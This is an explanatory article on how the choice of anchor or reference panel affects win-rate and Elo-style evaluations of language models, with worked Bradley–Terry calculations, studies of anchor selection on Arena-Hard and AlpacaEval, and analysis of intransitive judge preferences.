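# Choosing the models that other models are measured against

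## What a score against other models measures

Many evaluations score an AI model by comparing its answers with those of other models and recording which are better. The other models, or their stored outputs, form the *reference panel*, and the model being evaluated is the *target*. Suppose the same target wins 80% of its comparisons against one panel and 45% against another, with the same prompts and judge. Both figures are correct, and the difference comes entirely from the panels. Someone who sees only the 80% learns that the target usually beats that panel, but not whether its answers are good.

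### Measuring against a group or against a standard

Test designers faced this problem long before language models existed. The National Council on Measurement in Education's *Assessment Glossary* distinguishes two ways of interpreting a score. A norm-referenced interpretation compares a test taker with the distribution of scores in a reference population. A criterion-referenced interpretation compares the test taker's performance with a defined domain of knowledge or skill, regardless of how others scored.

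The psychologist Robert Glaser introduced criterion-referenced measurement in 1963, and James Popham tells the history in ASCD's *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (2014). During the Second World War, Glaser had tested bomber-crew trainees by comparing each one with earlier trainees. This worked well because the scores were spread out and the military only needed to pick the best applicants for a limited number of places. He later turned to programmed instruction, in which students work through small steps with immediate feedback. Its developers revised their materials until nearly every student reached the goal. Scores then bunched near the top, and ranking students against each other stopped making sense. Glaser instead proposed measuring how much of the material each student had mastered.

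Popham's example is a spelling test drawn from a list of 250 hard words. A student who spells 90% of the test words correctly has mastered about 90% of the list. The same student could be at the 98th, 78th or 30th percentile, depending on how well the comparison group spells. Like those percentiles, the 80% and 45% in the opening case change with the comparison group, even though the ability being measured stays the same.

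As Popham insists, the two labels strictly apply to interpretations of scores, not to tests. A school district can build a test to find out which skills its pupils have mastered and, some years later, draw up tables that compare each pupil with previous test takers, without changing the questions. AI benchmark results can also be interpreted both ways. A model that solves 70% of a fixed set of mathematics problems has a criterion-referenced score, and "third on the leaderboard" is a norm-referenced reading of the same result.

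Much of what people ask of a chatbot has no answer key, unlike a mathematics problem. For example, one user of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between the answers of two models, asked for a scene from a novel in which a wicked lamia coils around a wisecracking adventurer. Older automatic metrics compared a model's output with a reference text, and *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai et al., 2026) describes them as often ill-suited to such open-ended requests.

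An evaluator could still ask a judge, human or machine, to mark each answer out of 100. This requires relatively few judgments, since their number grows only in proportion to the number of answers. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues list its known weaknesses: absolute marks may separate two models less well than direct comparisons do, and they shift more when someone changes the judge or rewords its instructions.

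Rubrics offer a stricter fixed standard. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the judge reads a conversation and one rubric item, such as a requirement that the whole answer be in lower case, and returns true or false. An item with several conditions counts as met only if the answer meets them all. This criterion-referenced result suits requests whose requirements someone can write down beforehand. It suits the lamia scene less well, because two versions can satisfy every item while any reader would much prefer one of them.

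A comparison avoids this problem because the judge can say which of two scenes is better without defining a good scene. But as with Glaser's trainees, one answer can win even if both are bad.

### The parts of a comparison

Every evaluation of this kind has a target model, a panel of models to compare it with, a judge and a set of prompts. In the usual version, which Don-Yehiya and colleagues formalize, each model answers each of N prompts. For every prompt, the judge compares the target's answer with that of one fixed panel member, the *anchor*, and returns a verdict from −2 (a clear loss for the target) through 0 (a tie) to +2 (a clear win). The simplest way to turn these verdicts into a score is to count any win as 1, a tie as half and any loss as 0, then average over all prompts. This gives the *win rate*.

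The same benchmark can be run with different anchors. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* data come from 72 models and 500 prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge and a March 2023 version of GPT-4 as the anchor. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) also reports results on Arena-Hard-Auto, but uses Gemini-2.5-Pro as the anchor. A 60% score in one is not equivalent to a 60% score in the other, because they measure performance against different models.

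AlpacaEval, another benchmark of open-ended instructions, makes this more explicit. It publishes two main leaderboards over the same prompts. The older one uses GPT-4 as judge and OpenAI's text-davinci-003 as anchor, and GPT-4 wins 95.3% of the time. The table lists the anchor at exactly 50.0% with a standard error of zero, but this isn't a measurement, because a model can only tie with itself. The newer leaderboard uses GPT-4 Turbo as both anchor and judge, so a model's two win rates can differ because of either change.

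The win rate against an anchor is the most common of four signals that evaluators draw from other models. It is popular because it requires far fewer comparisons than testing every pair of models. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used 22 models, which make 231 pairs, and 750 prompts. Comparing every pair on every prompt took 173,250 comparisons for each judge, while using a single anchor took about 16,500.

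Evaluators who can run more pairings, or who collect votes from the public, usually turn the results into *ratings*, one number per model, estimated from all the models' wins and losses against each other. The *pool* is the set of all models whose comparisons enter that calculation, whether or not anyone chose them as a panel.

An evaluator can measure *disagreement* between models without deciding which answer is better. The evaluator puts the same question to several models and counts how often their answers differ, which is possible even when nobody knows the right answer. The judge only has to decide whether two answers mean the same thing.

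Lastly, the judge in a comparison can itself be a model. Its verdicts can go into a win rate or a rating just as human votes do, but the score then also depends on the judge's own preferences and blind spots.

### The Bradley–Terry model and the Elo scale

A win rate mixes up the strength of the target with the strength of the panel. To pull them apart, most leaderboards rely on the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each competitor a single strength and makes the chance of winning depend only on the difference between two strengths. If Ri and Rj are the ratings of models i and j, then

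P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(Ri − Rj)/400))

The 400 is a convention from Arpad Elo's chess rating system, and ratings in these units are on the *Elo scale*. For a lead of 100 points, the exponent is −0.25. Ten to that power is about 0.56, so the chance of winning is 1/1.56, or 64%. A lead of 400 points gives 1/1.1, or 91%, which is odds of ten to one. At 800 points, the odds are a hundred to one and the chance is 99%. So the first 400 points of a lead raise the expected win rate by 41 percentage points, and the next 400 by about eight.

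Four-digit ratings often make the gaps between models on real leaderboards look larger than they are. *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a December update from LMSYS, the group that launched the site, listed sixteen models, with ratings from 1217 for GPT-4-Turbo down to 1016 for PPLX-7B-Online. By the formula, the top model would lose to the bottom one about one time in four.

The formula can also convert a win rate into a gap. Suppose each panel in the opening case consists of a single anchor. The target wins 80% of the time against the first anchor, which means odds of four to one and puts it 241 points above that anchor. It wins 45% of the time against the second, which puts it 35 points below. The second anchor must then be about 276 points stronger than the first, and should win 83% of the comparisons between them. This prediction doesn't require comparing the two anchors directly, but doing so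 would test it.

The conversion fails when the panel has several models. A target rated 1500 wins 50% of its comparisons with another model rated 1500 and 99% of those with a model rated 700, so its average against the two is about 75%. It would win 91% against a single opponent rated 1100, the midpoint of the two ratings. An average win rate therefore depends on the spread of the panel's ratings as well as the panel's strength, which is a good reason to keep the results for each opponent separate and fit ratings to them.

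Papers often write the rating model in natural units, which doesn't change the predicted chances of winning. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (Kargi and Salinas, 2026) gives each model a strength θ. The chance of winning is the logistic function of the difference between two strengths, and the published rating is 1500 + (400/ln 10)θ, so one unit of θ is about 174 Elo points.

The 1500 in that expression doesn't affect the predicted win rates. Adding 1,000 points to every rating in a pool leaves each difference Ri − Rj unchanged, and the win rates depend only on those differences. The comparisons therefore don't determine where zero is, and whoever builds the leaderboard has to choose it. Kargi and Salinas include a small penalty on large strengths in their fit. One effect is to keep the average strength in the pool at zero, so a rating of 1500 on their scale means "average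 for this pool".

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis instead pins its scale to one model. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the firm fixed DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's rating at 1600 on GDPval-AA v2.1, a set of 220 knowledge-work tasks. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced that it had re-anchored the Elo scale of this benchmark family so that ratings would move less as new models arrived. The difference between ratings on two different anchorings is meaningless, and so is a comparison between a 1600 on this scale and a 1600 on some other site.

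Ratings based on win rates within a pool of models can't measure progress that the whole pool shares. If every model became 200 points stronger, the win rates among them would stay the same, and so would the leaderboard.

### Updating after each game or fitting all the results at once

Elo's system and the Bradley–Terry model share the formula above, and people often use the names interchangeably, but they calculate ratings differently. Elo's method updates ratings one game at a time. *Elo Uncovered* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023) gives a player's new rating after each game as R + K(S − E), where R is the old rating, S is the actual result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss), E is the chance of winning that the formula gave beforehand, and K sets the size of the update. Chess commonly uses a K of 16 for experienced players and 32 for novices.

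Each update starts from the current ratings, so the order of the games matters. If models A and B both start at 1400 with K at 32, and A wins the first game and loses the second, A's rating rises to 1416 and then falls to about 1398.5. If A loses first and then wins, it finishes at about 1401.5. Each model has one win in both cases, but A ranks below B in the first case and above B in the second.

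Elo ratings give recent games more weight, which is partly an advantage in chess because players improve and decline, but a language model with fixed weights doesn't change. Boubdir and colleagues simulated 1,000 games between two models, then reshuffled the same results into different orders and recomputed the ratings. When one model won 60% of the games, a single order gave stable ratings. With win probabilities near 50%, the two models' ratings kept crossing, and a large K, which lets each game move the ratings further, made this worse. Averaging over at least 100 orders removed most of the instability but didn't always produce the right ranking. In one simulation with three models, A was meant to be slightly better than B, yet B still finished 20 points ahead after averaging over 100 orders with K at 1. Averaging over shuffled orders reduces the effect of order, but neither it nor any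 other way of computing ratings can correct for a set of near-even games that the weaker model happened to win more often.

A Bradley–Terry fit uses all the results at once, so their order doesn't affect the ratings. Given a set of ratings, the formula assigns a probability to each recorded win and loss, and the fit finds the ratings that make the whole record most probable. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss.

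Chatbot Arena began with sequential Elo and by 2023 was averaging over 1,000 shuffles of its votes to keep the ratings steady. That December, LMSYS switched to the joint fit because it had the entire history of games and most of its models did not change. The two methods gave very similar average ratings and almost the same rankings, but the joint fit estimated uncertainty better. The old confidence intervals had been too wide, and the new ones were appropriately wider for recently added models with few votes. LMArena, the company that grew out of the project, also uses a Bradley–Terry model in the software behind its leaderboards.

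### What the ratings take for granted

A joint fit produces a rating for every model from almost any table of wins and losses. The ratings are meaningful only if three assumptions hold, and the fit does not test those assumptions.

One assumption is that a single strength describes each model. If so, the gaps in strength between models have to add up, as they did for the two anchors in the worked example. If those anchors split their comparisons evenly, instead of the 83% that the rating model predicts, no set of ratings would reproduce all three results. This could easily happen if, say, one anchor writes good code and poor fiction and the other does the reverse.

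A model's strength also has to stay constant while votes are collected. LMSYS had this problem with hosted models, which their owners can change without notice. It had been pooling the votes for two versions of GPT-4, and when it separated them, the older version scored 1201 and the newer one 1152. LMSYS offered three possible explanations. Users may have preferred the older version, the mix of users and prompts may have changed around July 2023, or the comparison may have been unfair because the older version had left the site by then and never faced the models that joined later. Only the first explanation is about GPT-4 itself. To investigate, LMSYS put the older version back online and matched it directly against the newer one. After 1,000 new votes, the older version was still performing well, which is some evidence against the idea that it had scored higher only because its opponents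 were favorable.

The remaining assumption is that the judge's verdicts track quality. The Bradley–Terry formula has no term for the judge, so whatever the judge likes counts as strength. Kargi and Salinas point out that Gemini-2.5's reported win rate on the Arena-Hard leaderboard is 79.0% under one judge and 49.1% under another, which moves it from second place to eighth. The published margins of error, 2 and 2.5 percentage points, cover chance variation from using a limited set of comparisons. Adding more prompts would shrink those margins but would not close the 30-point gap between the judges.

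## How much a comparison tells when one model is far stronger

The margin of error on a rating depends on both the number of comparisons and how evenly matched the models are. If one model almost always beats another, one more win is expected and adds little information about the size of the gap.

### The information in one comparison

Let d be the difference in strength between two models, in natural units, and p the chance that the stronger one wins, so that p = 1/(1 + e^(−d)). An evaluator sees wins and losses and has to work back from them to d. A steep curve helps, because a small change in d then makes a visible change in the win rate. The slope of this curve is p(1 − p). Noise hurts, and a single result that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise also has a variance of p(1 − p). The *Fisher information*, the standard measure of how much one result helps to pin down d, is the square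 of the slope divided by the variance:

[p(1 − p)]² / [p(1 − p)] = p(1 − p)

After N comparisons, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 1/√(N × p(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the stronger model wins. The error increases as the gap grows. Single results become less noisy, but the win-probability curve flattens at the same rate, and the information from each comparison depends on the square of the curve's slope. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) derives the same term for rating a whole pool of models, with each comparison adding p(1 − p) for the pair involved.

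A comparison gives the most information, 0.25, when the two models are equally strong, and the information falls slowly at first as the gap in strength widens. The last column of this table is for two targets 100 points apart, with an anchor at the given distance from their midpoint.

| Gap in Elo points | Stronger model wins | p(1 − p) | Comparisons needed for the same precision | Difference in win rate between the two targets |
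|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 1× | 14.3 points |
| 200 | 76% | 0.183 | 1.4× | 10.5 points |
| 400 | 91% | 0.083 | 3.0× | 4.8 points |
| 600 | 97% | 0.030 | 8.4× | 1.7 points |
| 800 | 99% | 0.0098 | 25.5× | 0.6 points |

With 500 comparisons, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 16 Elo points between equal models, 27 points at a gap of 400 and 79 points at a gap of 800. At 800 points, the weaker model should win about five of the 500, so the estimate depends almost entirely on those few wins. If the weaker model wins three, the estimated gap is 888 points, and if it wins seven, 739. Between two equal models, changing four verdicts would move the estimate by less than six points.

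These figures assume that the judge would give the same verdict again. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 repeatedly compare answers by GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini to the same 500 prompts, with identical instructions each time. On average, the outcome (win, tie or loss) changed on 21.2% of the prompts from one run to another. Most of the changes were on prompts where the judge had only a weak preference, but 5.5% of outcomes changed even among the prompts with the clearest verdicts in a separate run. A judge that varies this much can hardly show whether a model loses 1% of the time or 2%, although a 1% loss rate means a gap of about 800 points and a 2% rate means a gap of 676.

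### Ranking two targets against one anchor

People usually want to know which of two targets is better, and care less about how far each one is from the anchor. Suppose the targets are 100 rating points apart. Against an anchor midway between them, they win 57% and 43% of the time, a difference of 14 percentage points. Against an anchor 400 points below their midpoint, they win 93% and 88%, a difference of only 5 percentage points. An anchor 400 points above the midpoint is just as bad, because they win 12% and 7%.

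Detecting a difference a third as large would normally take nine times as many comparisons. Here it takes about three times as many, because win rates near 0% or 100% also vary less by chance. At larger gaps, the lower variation is not enough to make up for the smaller difference. With an anchor 800 points away and 500 prompts, the expected difference between the two targets is smaller than its standard error, if the results are independent.

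When every comparison involves the same anchor, a Bradley–Terry fit adds no information to the win rates, because it calculates each target's rating from that target's win rate alone.

Platforms can avoid most lopsided pairings by choosing which models to compare as votes come in. *Inclusion Arena* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a leaderboard that collects votes inside consumer apps. A new model first goes through placement matches, which work like a binary search. It is compared with a model from the middle of the ranking, then with one from the middle of the upper or lower half, depending on the result, and so on until its approximate position is clear. After that, the platform mostly pairs it with models of similar rating. This gives better ratings than random pairing for the same number of votes, but Wang and colleagues note that if the permitted rating gap is too small, few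 comparisons connect the top of the ranking to the bottom.

*Reviving The Classics* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about which pairs of answers people should label to train a reward model, a model that learns to score answers from human preferences. A useful pair has an uncertain winner, and the pairs together should cover a wide range of differences.

Models of intermediate strength help to measure a wide gap between two others. Suppose two models are 800 points apart and the evaluator can run 1,000 comparisons. Comparing each model 500 times with a third model halfway between them gives an estimate with about half the variance of 1,000 direct comparisons. The estimate is right only if the two smaller gaps add up to the full gap, as the rating model assumes.

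### When a model wins every comparison

The problem is worst when a model never loses. In *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players*, Glickman (2026) gives the example of a player who beats another five times in a row. If p is the first player's chance of winning each game, the probability of this record is p⁵, which increases until p reaches 1. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that requires an infinite gap in strength, so for any finite rating of the winner, a higher one fits the record better.

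Statisticians call this *separation*. In a larger pool, ratings are finite only if, however the competitors are split into two groups, some member of each group has beaten some member of the other, a condition that goes back to Lester Ford in 1957. A single undefeated model breaks the condition, and so does a group of new models that never loses to any of the old ones. *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models* (2018) fits a Bradley–Terry model to the first 262 games of the 2014–15 NBA season, during which the Philadelphia 76ers had not yet won a game. Its plot of ordinary estimates leaves out the 76ers because their estimate is minus infinity.

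Leaderboards still have to report a number, so their software adds imaginary results to the data. Glickman describes two ways to do this. One gives each model in every pair δ imaginary wins over the other, where δ can be a fraction. The second gives every model an equal number of imaginary wins and losses against a phantom player of fixed strength. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) derives the second method, with one win and one loss per model, from a prior that treats every chance of winning between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

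All these methods produce finite ratings, but they disagree widely about an undefeated model:

- With δ at 1, the record of five wins and no losses becomes six against one, which is a gap of 311 Elo points.
- With one imaginary win and one imaginary loss against a phantom player, the gap is 382 points.
- With δ at 1/98, it is 1,076 points. This is Glickman's value for an analyst who thinks that one win alone should imply a 99% chance of winning again.

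If a model wins every comparison, adding more comparisons doesn't show how much stronger it is. After 500 straight wins, the rating gap is 1,080 points with δ at 1 and 1,876 with δ at 1/98. With δ at 1, the gap rises to 1,200 after 1,000 straight wins, so the rating keeps growing with the number of prompts even if the models stay the same. Two targets that both win all 500 comparisons against an anchor get identical ratings, however much they differ in strength.

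An analyst can choose the penalty by *cross-validation*, fitting the ratings to part of the results with different penalties and keeping the one that best predicts the rest. But Glickman warns that highly separated data, where the rating depends most on the penalty, may not contain enough information to make a stable choice.

Penalties also affect ratings that would have been finite without them. Glickman fitted ratings to all 2,430 games of the 2025 Major League Baseball regular season, in which every team both won and lost. The ordinary fit gave the Milwaukee Brewers a 79.7% chance of beating the Colorado Rockies. With a phantom player and a penalty chosen by cross-validation, that chance fell to 70.8%. The ratings of teams near the average hardly changed. If one AI model in a pool is far ahead, a penalty shrinks its lead more than anything else in the table.

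An alternative is to report no number for such a gap. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* removes any games whose outcomes would get an estimated probability of 0 or 1, and estimates strengths from the rest. For the removed games, it records only that one side ranks above the other. This is less convenient for a leaderboard, but an unbroken run of wins can establish only which side is stronger, not by how much.

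### The anchors of AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard

The two best-known benchmarks that use an anchor have had to replace it. AlpacaEval's anchor in 2023 was text-davinci-003, and GPT-4 had a 95.3% win rate against it. That corresponds to a gap of about 520 Elo points, at which a comparison provides less than a fifth of the information it would between equal models. A model 100 Elo points stronger than GPT-4 would have scored about 97.3%, only two percentage points more.

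On January 3, 2024, AlpacaEval switched to GPT-4 Turbo as its anchor. The stated reasons were to make the benchmark more challenging and its metric better reflect the state of the art. The new anchor was among the strongest models of its time.

When Arena-Hard launched in April 2024, it compared models with the March 2023 version of GPT-4, which the benchmark's makers at Arena called a "strong baseline model". The judge sees each pair of answers in both orders. A heavy loss lowers a model's score more than a narrow one, and in the scoring Yorke describes, a strong preference counts as three wins.

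Arena-Hard's anchor was strong in 2023 but no longer extreme when the benchmark appeared. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, scores ranged from 23% to 78%, or from about 210 Elo points below the anchor to 220 above it. Arena tested the benchmark on twenty leading models and found that 87.4% of the pairs had confidence intervals that did not overlap. Models soon improved, though. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), the paper on Arena-Hard, reports that a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, one of Google's smaller and cheaper models, wins 78.6% against the same anchor.

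Version 2.0 followed in 2025 with new prompts and two anchors. OpenAI's o3-mini is the anchor for 500 hard prompts, mostly programming and mathematics, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash for 250 creative writing prompts. Arena had written in 2024 that it hoped to upgrade the benchmark often.

Even the new anchors were well below the best models of their own year. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 wins 86.8% of comparisons against them on the hard prompts and 92.4% on creative writing, after an adjustment for style. By the rating formula, o3 leads by about 330 and 430 points. On creative writing, an evaluator would need about three and a half times as many comparisons to measure o3 as precisely as a model equal to the anchor. Yorke's experiments in October 2026 still used o3-mini as the baseline, although models much stronger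 than o3 existed by then.

### Trying 22 models as anchors

Neither benchmark's developers chose its anchor by testing alternatives. Don-Yehiya and colleagues did, using the prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0 and trying each of 22 models as the anchor. They checked the results against a ranking based on comparisons of every pair of models, 866,250 in total across five judges.

They measured an anchor's quality with *Kendall's τ*, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A value of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. They compared each anchor's ranking with the judge's ranking from all pairs and with the human ranking on Chatbot Arena as of September 2025.

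| Judge | Best anchor vs. all pairs | o3 vs. all pairs | Best anchor vs. humans | o3 vs. humans | All pairs vs. humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.957 | 0.818 | 0.581 | 0.324 | 0.495 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.948 | 0.662 | 0.590 | 0.305 | 0.514 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.957 | 0.766 | 0.495 | 0.200 | 0.419 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.965 | 0.801 | 0.505 | 0.295 | 0.429 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.965 | 0.818 | 0.419 | 0.257 | 0.333 |

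The anchor figures here come from the paper's per-anchor lists for each judge. The last column comes from its summary table, which gives somewhat different values for the best and worst anchors. For DeepSeek-V3 against the all-pairs ranking, for example, the table gives 0.983 and 0.844, while the list gives 0.957 and 0.818.

The strongest model in the set, o3, was the worst of the 22 anchors under every judge and against both kinds of ranking. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best anchor was Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranking open model from Google. Using it as the anchor put 5 of the 231 pairs in the wrong order relative to the full comparison, while using o3 put 21 in the wrong order.

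These correlations are highest for anchors ranked in the middle and fall toward both ends. The drop is more consistent for strong anchors than for weak ones. Llama 4 Maverick, a weak model in this set, was the second-worst anchor when DeepSeek-V3 was the judge but one of the better ones when GPT-OSS 120B was, though the models' ranks also changed from judge to judge.

A smaller test on AlpacaEval's prompts, with 11 models and DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, gave clearer evidence against weak anchors. The worst anchor was Falcon 40B Instruct, an early open model, which led to 11 of the 55 model pairs being ranked in the wrong order. A preview version of GPT-4 Turbo, the model family AlpacaEval uses for its own anchor, was second worst with six. Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2 72B were the best, with one each.

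#### Why the strongest model did badly

p(1 − p) largely explains this. o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts. If every target loses to the anchor on a prompt, that prompt gives a ranking based on wins and losses no information about which target is better.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues turn this into a measure called *informativeness*. They take every pair of targets on every prompt and count how often the two get different verdicts against the anchor. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the least informative anchors were o3, at 45.5%, and Llama 4 Maverick, at 50.9%. The official anchor for the hard prompts, o3-mini, scored highest, at 61.1%, so it was a good choice for this group of models.

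If verdicts are only wins and losses, two similar targets that each beat the anchor with probability p will get different verdicts with probability 2p(1 − p), assuming the results are independent. This is 50% for an evenly matched anchor and 17% for one 400 points away. Observed informativeness can exceed 50% because the judge can give five verdicts, and a slight loss counts as different from a clear loss. This is also how o3 can have an informativeness of 45.5% while beating every other model on two thirds of the prompts. The rankings used only wins, ties and losses, so o3's disadvantage there was larger than its informativeness suggests.

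High informativeness doesn't guarantee a good ranking. A judge that chose among the five verdicts at random would produce an informativeness of 80%, since two random verdicts would match only one time in five. The measure is useful for comparing anchors under the same judge, where it accounted for about 59% of the variation in how well they reproduced the full ranking. Even so, Gemma 3 27B, the anchor that reproduced that ranking best, was only average in informativeness.

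A small sample is also enough to estimate how informative an anchor is. Don-Yehiya and colleagues drew 10 prompts and between 3 and 22 models at random, and their estimates for the 22 anchors correlated at 0.86 or higher with the full results. The strongest and weakest models always ranked among the three least informative anchors.

#### How many prompts are enough

Suppose an evaluator wants to show that target A is better than target B, using only the prompts on which their verdicts against the anchor differ. If A does better on 55% of those prompts, the evaluator needs 617 of them for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result in a one-sided test at the 5% level. Many prompts give both targets the same verdict, so the total needed is 617 divided by the informativeness (the share of prompts on which the verdicts differ). That is about 1,012 prompts with the best anchor and 1,372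 with o3, both more than the 750 in Arena-Hard v2.0.

Larger differences take far fewer prompts to detect. If A does better on 60% of the differing prompts, 251 prompts are enough with the best anchor and 341 with o3. A test that also uses the size of each win or loss needs somewhat fewer prompts. In a simulation with an informativeness of 54%, where A did better on 55% of the differing prompts, it needed 930 prompts, while the simpler test needed 1,143.

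AlpacaEval's own early analysis found that 150 prompts could separate 74 of 78 pairs of models, but the models on that leaderboard had win rates from about 15% to 95%, and such different models are easy to tell apart even with a poor anchor. Published papers more often report small improvements. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) collected 53 published win-rate comparisons and found a median claimed gain of 7.0 percentage points. In 37 of them, the gain was too small to detect reliably with the number of prompts used.

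Closely matched models can also switch ranks even when the prompts stay the same. Yorke scored GPT-4.1 mini by Arena-Hard's method in three identical runs and ranked it among 27 other models with published results. It came 11th, 7th and 11th, because several models ranked near it scored within about two points of each other.

Adding prompts helps most anchors but was not enough for o3. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, it took around 600 prompts for the average anchor to agree with the human ranking about as well as the full comparison did. o3 was still far behind at 750. It may need many more prompts, or judges may order models differently when comparing them with o3 than when comparing them with each other, which would be a form of intransitivity.

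Using several anchors also helps, though the first choice still matters. Ranking models with a single random anchor gave an average correlation of 0.92 with DeepSeek-V3's full ranking, and adding more anchors raised it. Using the strongest model as the only anchor gave a correlation of 0.82.

#### Comparing the anchor with the judge

Evaluators usually put more effort into choosing a judge than an anchor. Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that the anchor matters at least as much. Among their five judges, the correlation between the all-pairs ranking and the human ranking ranged from 0.333 to 0.514, a difference of 0.181. In their summary table, the best and worst anchors for a given judge differed by 0.181 to 0.305.

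This comparison favors the anchor somewhat. The best and worst of 22 options tend to be further apart than the best and worst of five, even if the typical effect is the same. For every judge, the best anchor also agreed with humans better than the full comparison did, although an anchor only approximates the full comparison with fewer judgments. Some of that advantage is probably luck, since nobody could have known beforehand which anchor would do best.

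A fairer estimate compares the results of using o3 as the anchor with those of the full comparison. In the table, using o3 lowers the correlation with the human ranking by 0.08 to 0.22, depending on the judge. That drop is still about as large as the difference between the best and worst judges, and people do make the mistake of choosing the strongest available model as the anchor.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend a mediocre anchor in their paper's title, but they point out that "mediocre" is relative to the models being ranked. For a group of models close to o3 in strength, o3 could be a good anchor and Gemma 3 27B a poor one. An anchor that starts in the middle of the inverted U can therefore move toward the weak end as stronger models arrive.

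## When preferences do not fit a single ranking

The Bradley–Terry model requires the gap in strength between A and C to equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C, but real win rates often break this rule. *Intransitivity* means preferences that do not fit one ranking. In the *hard* form, the preferences make a cycle, such as A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. In the *soft* form, there may be no cycle, but no set of strengths reproduces the win rates.

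### Cycles and gaps that do not add up

Suppose A beats B in 60% of comparisons, B beats C in 60%, and C beats A in 60%. These preferences form a cycle, so they are an example of hard intransitivity.

If A instead beats C in 55% of comparisons and the other two results stay the same, the cycle disappears and the natural order is A, B, C. But a 60% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 70 Elo points. Since A beats B and B beats C at that rate, A should lead C by about 141 points and win 69% of the time. Its 55% win rate corresponds to a lead of only 35 points, a mismatch called soft intransitivity.

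| Anchor | Ranking when C beats A 60% | Ranking when A beats C 55% |
|---|---|---|
| A | C 60%, A 50%, B 40% | A 50%, C 45%, B 40% |
| B | A 60%, B 50%, C 40% | A 60%, B 50%, C 40% |
| C | B 60%, C 50%, A 40% | B 60%, A 55%, C 50% |

In both cases, each anchor gives a different ranking. These win rates are exact, so even unlimited prompts would not make the rankings agree.

Smaller departures from the rating model can be harmless. If A beat C 65% of the time, no ratings would fit, but all three anchors would still give the order A, B, C. Anchors agree as long as A's win rate over C is at least as high as both A's win rate over B and B's win rate over C, a condition statisticians call *strong stochastic transitivity*. The Bradley–Terry model has a stricter condition. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018), on rating players of games, proves that one rating per player can reproduce the win probabilities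 only if the log-odds around every loop sum to zero. On the Elo scale, the sum around the loop from A to B to C and back to A differs from zero by 211 points in the first example and 106 in the second.

A cycle can arise even if the judge ranks the models consistently on every prompt. Suppose a third of the prompts ask for code, a third for fiction and a third for facts. The judge ranks the models A, B, C on code, B, C, A on fiction and C, A, B on facts. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each on two thirds of the prompts. This is Condorcet's voting paradox with prompts in place of voters. Conversely, inconsistent preferences on single prompts can cancel out in the average and leave no cycle.

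A benchmark with one anchor can't detect any of this, because it never compares the targets with each other.

### Twenty models on AlpacaEval

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared every pair of 20 models on their answers to AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. They also tested GPT-3.5-Turbo as a judge on selected groups of three models. They recorded the probability that the judge gave to each answer being better, rather than only which answer it chose. They showed the judge each pair of answers twice in each order and averaged the four results.

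Their first measure is the share of prompts on which the three verdicts contradict each other:

share = (number of prompts with intransitive verdicts) / N

This measure is crude. If A certainly beats B and B certainly beats C, it treats a 49% chance of A beating C just like a 0% chance. The second measure therefore asks how far each probability is from the one that the other two pairs imply. For A against B, the implied probability q satisfies

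log-odds(q_AB) = log-odds(p_AC) − log-odds(p_BC)

The deviation for a prompt is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between p and q, averaged over the three pairs. This divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and it is zero when they are identical.

The table gives the first measure for four groups of three models. Xu and colleagues treated probabilities between 47.5% and 52.5% as ties, and also repeated the count without ties.

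| Models compared | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, no ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, no ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5 72B, Mistral 7B (far apart) | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% | 1.12% |
| Yi 34B, Qwen1.5 72B, Mistral 7B (first two close) | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% | 1.86% |
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5 72B, Claude 3 Sonnet (last two close) | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% | 0.25% |
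| Qwen1.5 72B, Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 (all close) | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% | 1.99% |

With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, comparisons between models of similar strength produced more intransitivity. The second measure also rose, from 0.112 for models far apart in strength to 0.143 for closely matched ones. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, the second measure was about 0.26 for every group.

Most of the intransitive verdicts involve a tie, such as A tying with B and B with C while A beats C. This is reasonable, since two differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one. Without ties, the only intransitive verdicts are cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. GPT-4-Turbo produced cycles on at most 2.9% of prompts, compared with 25% for a judge that picks winners at random.

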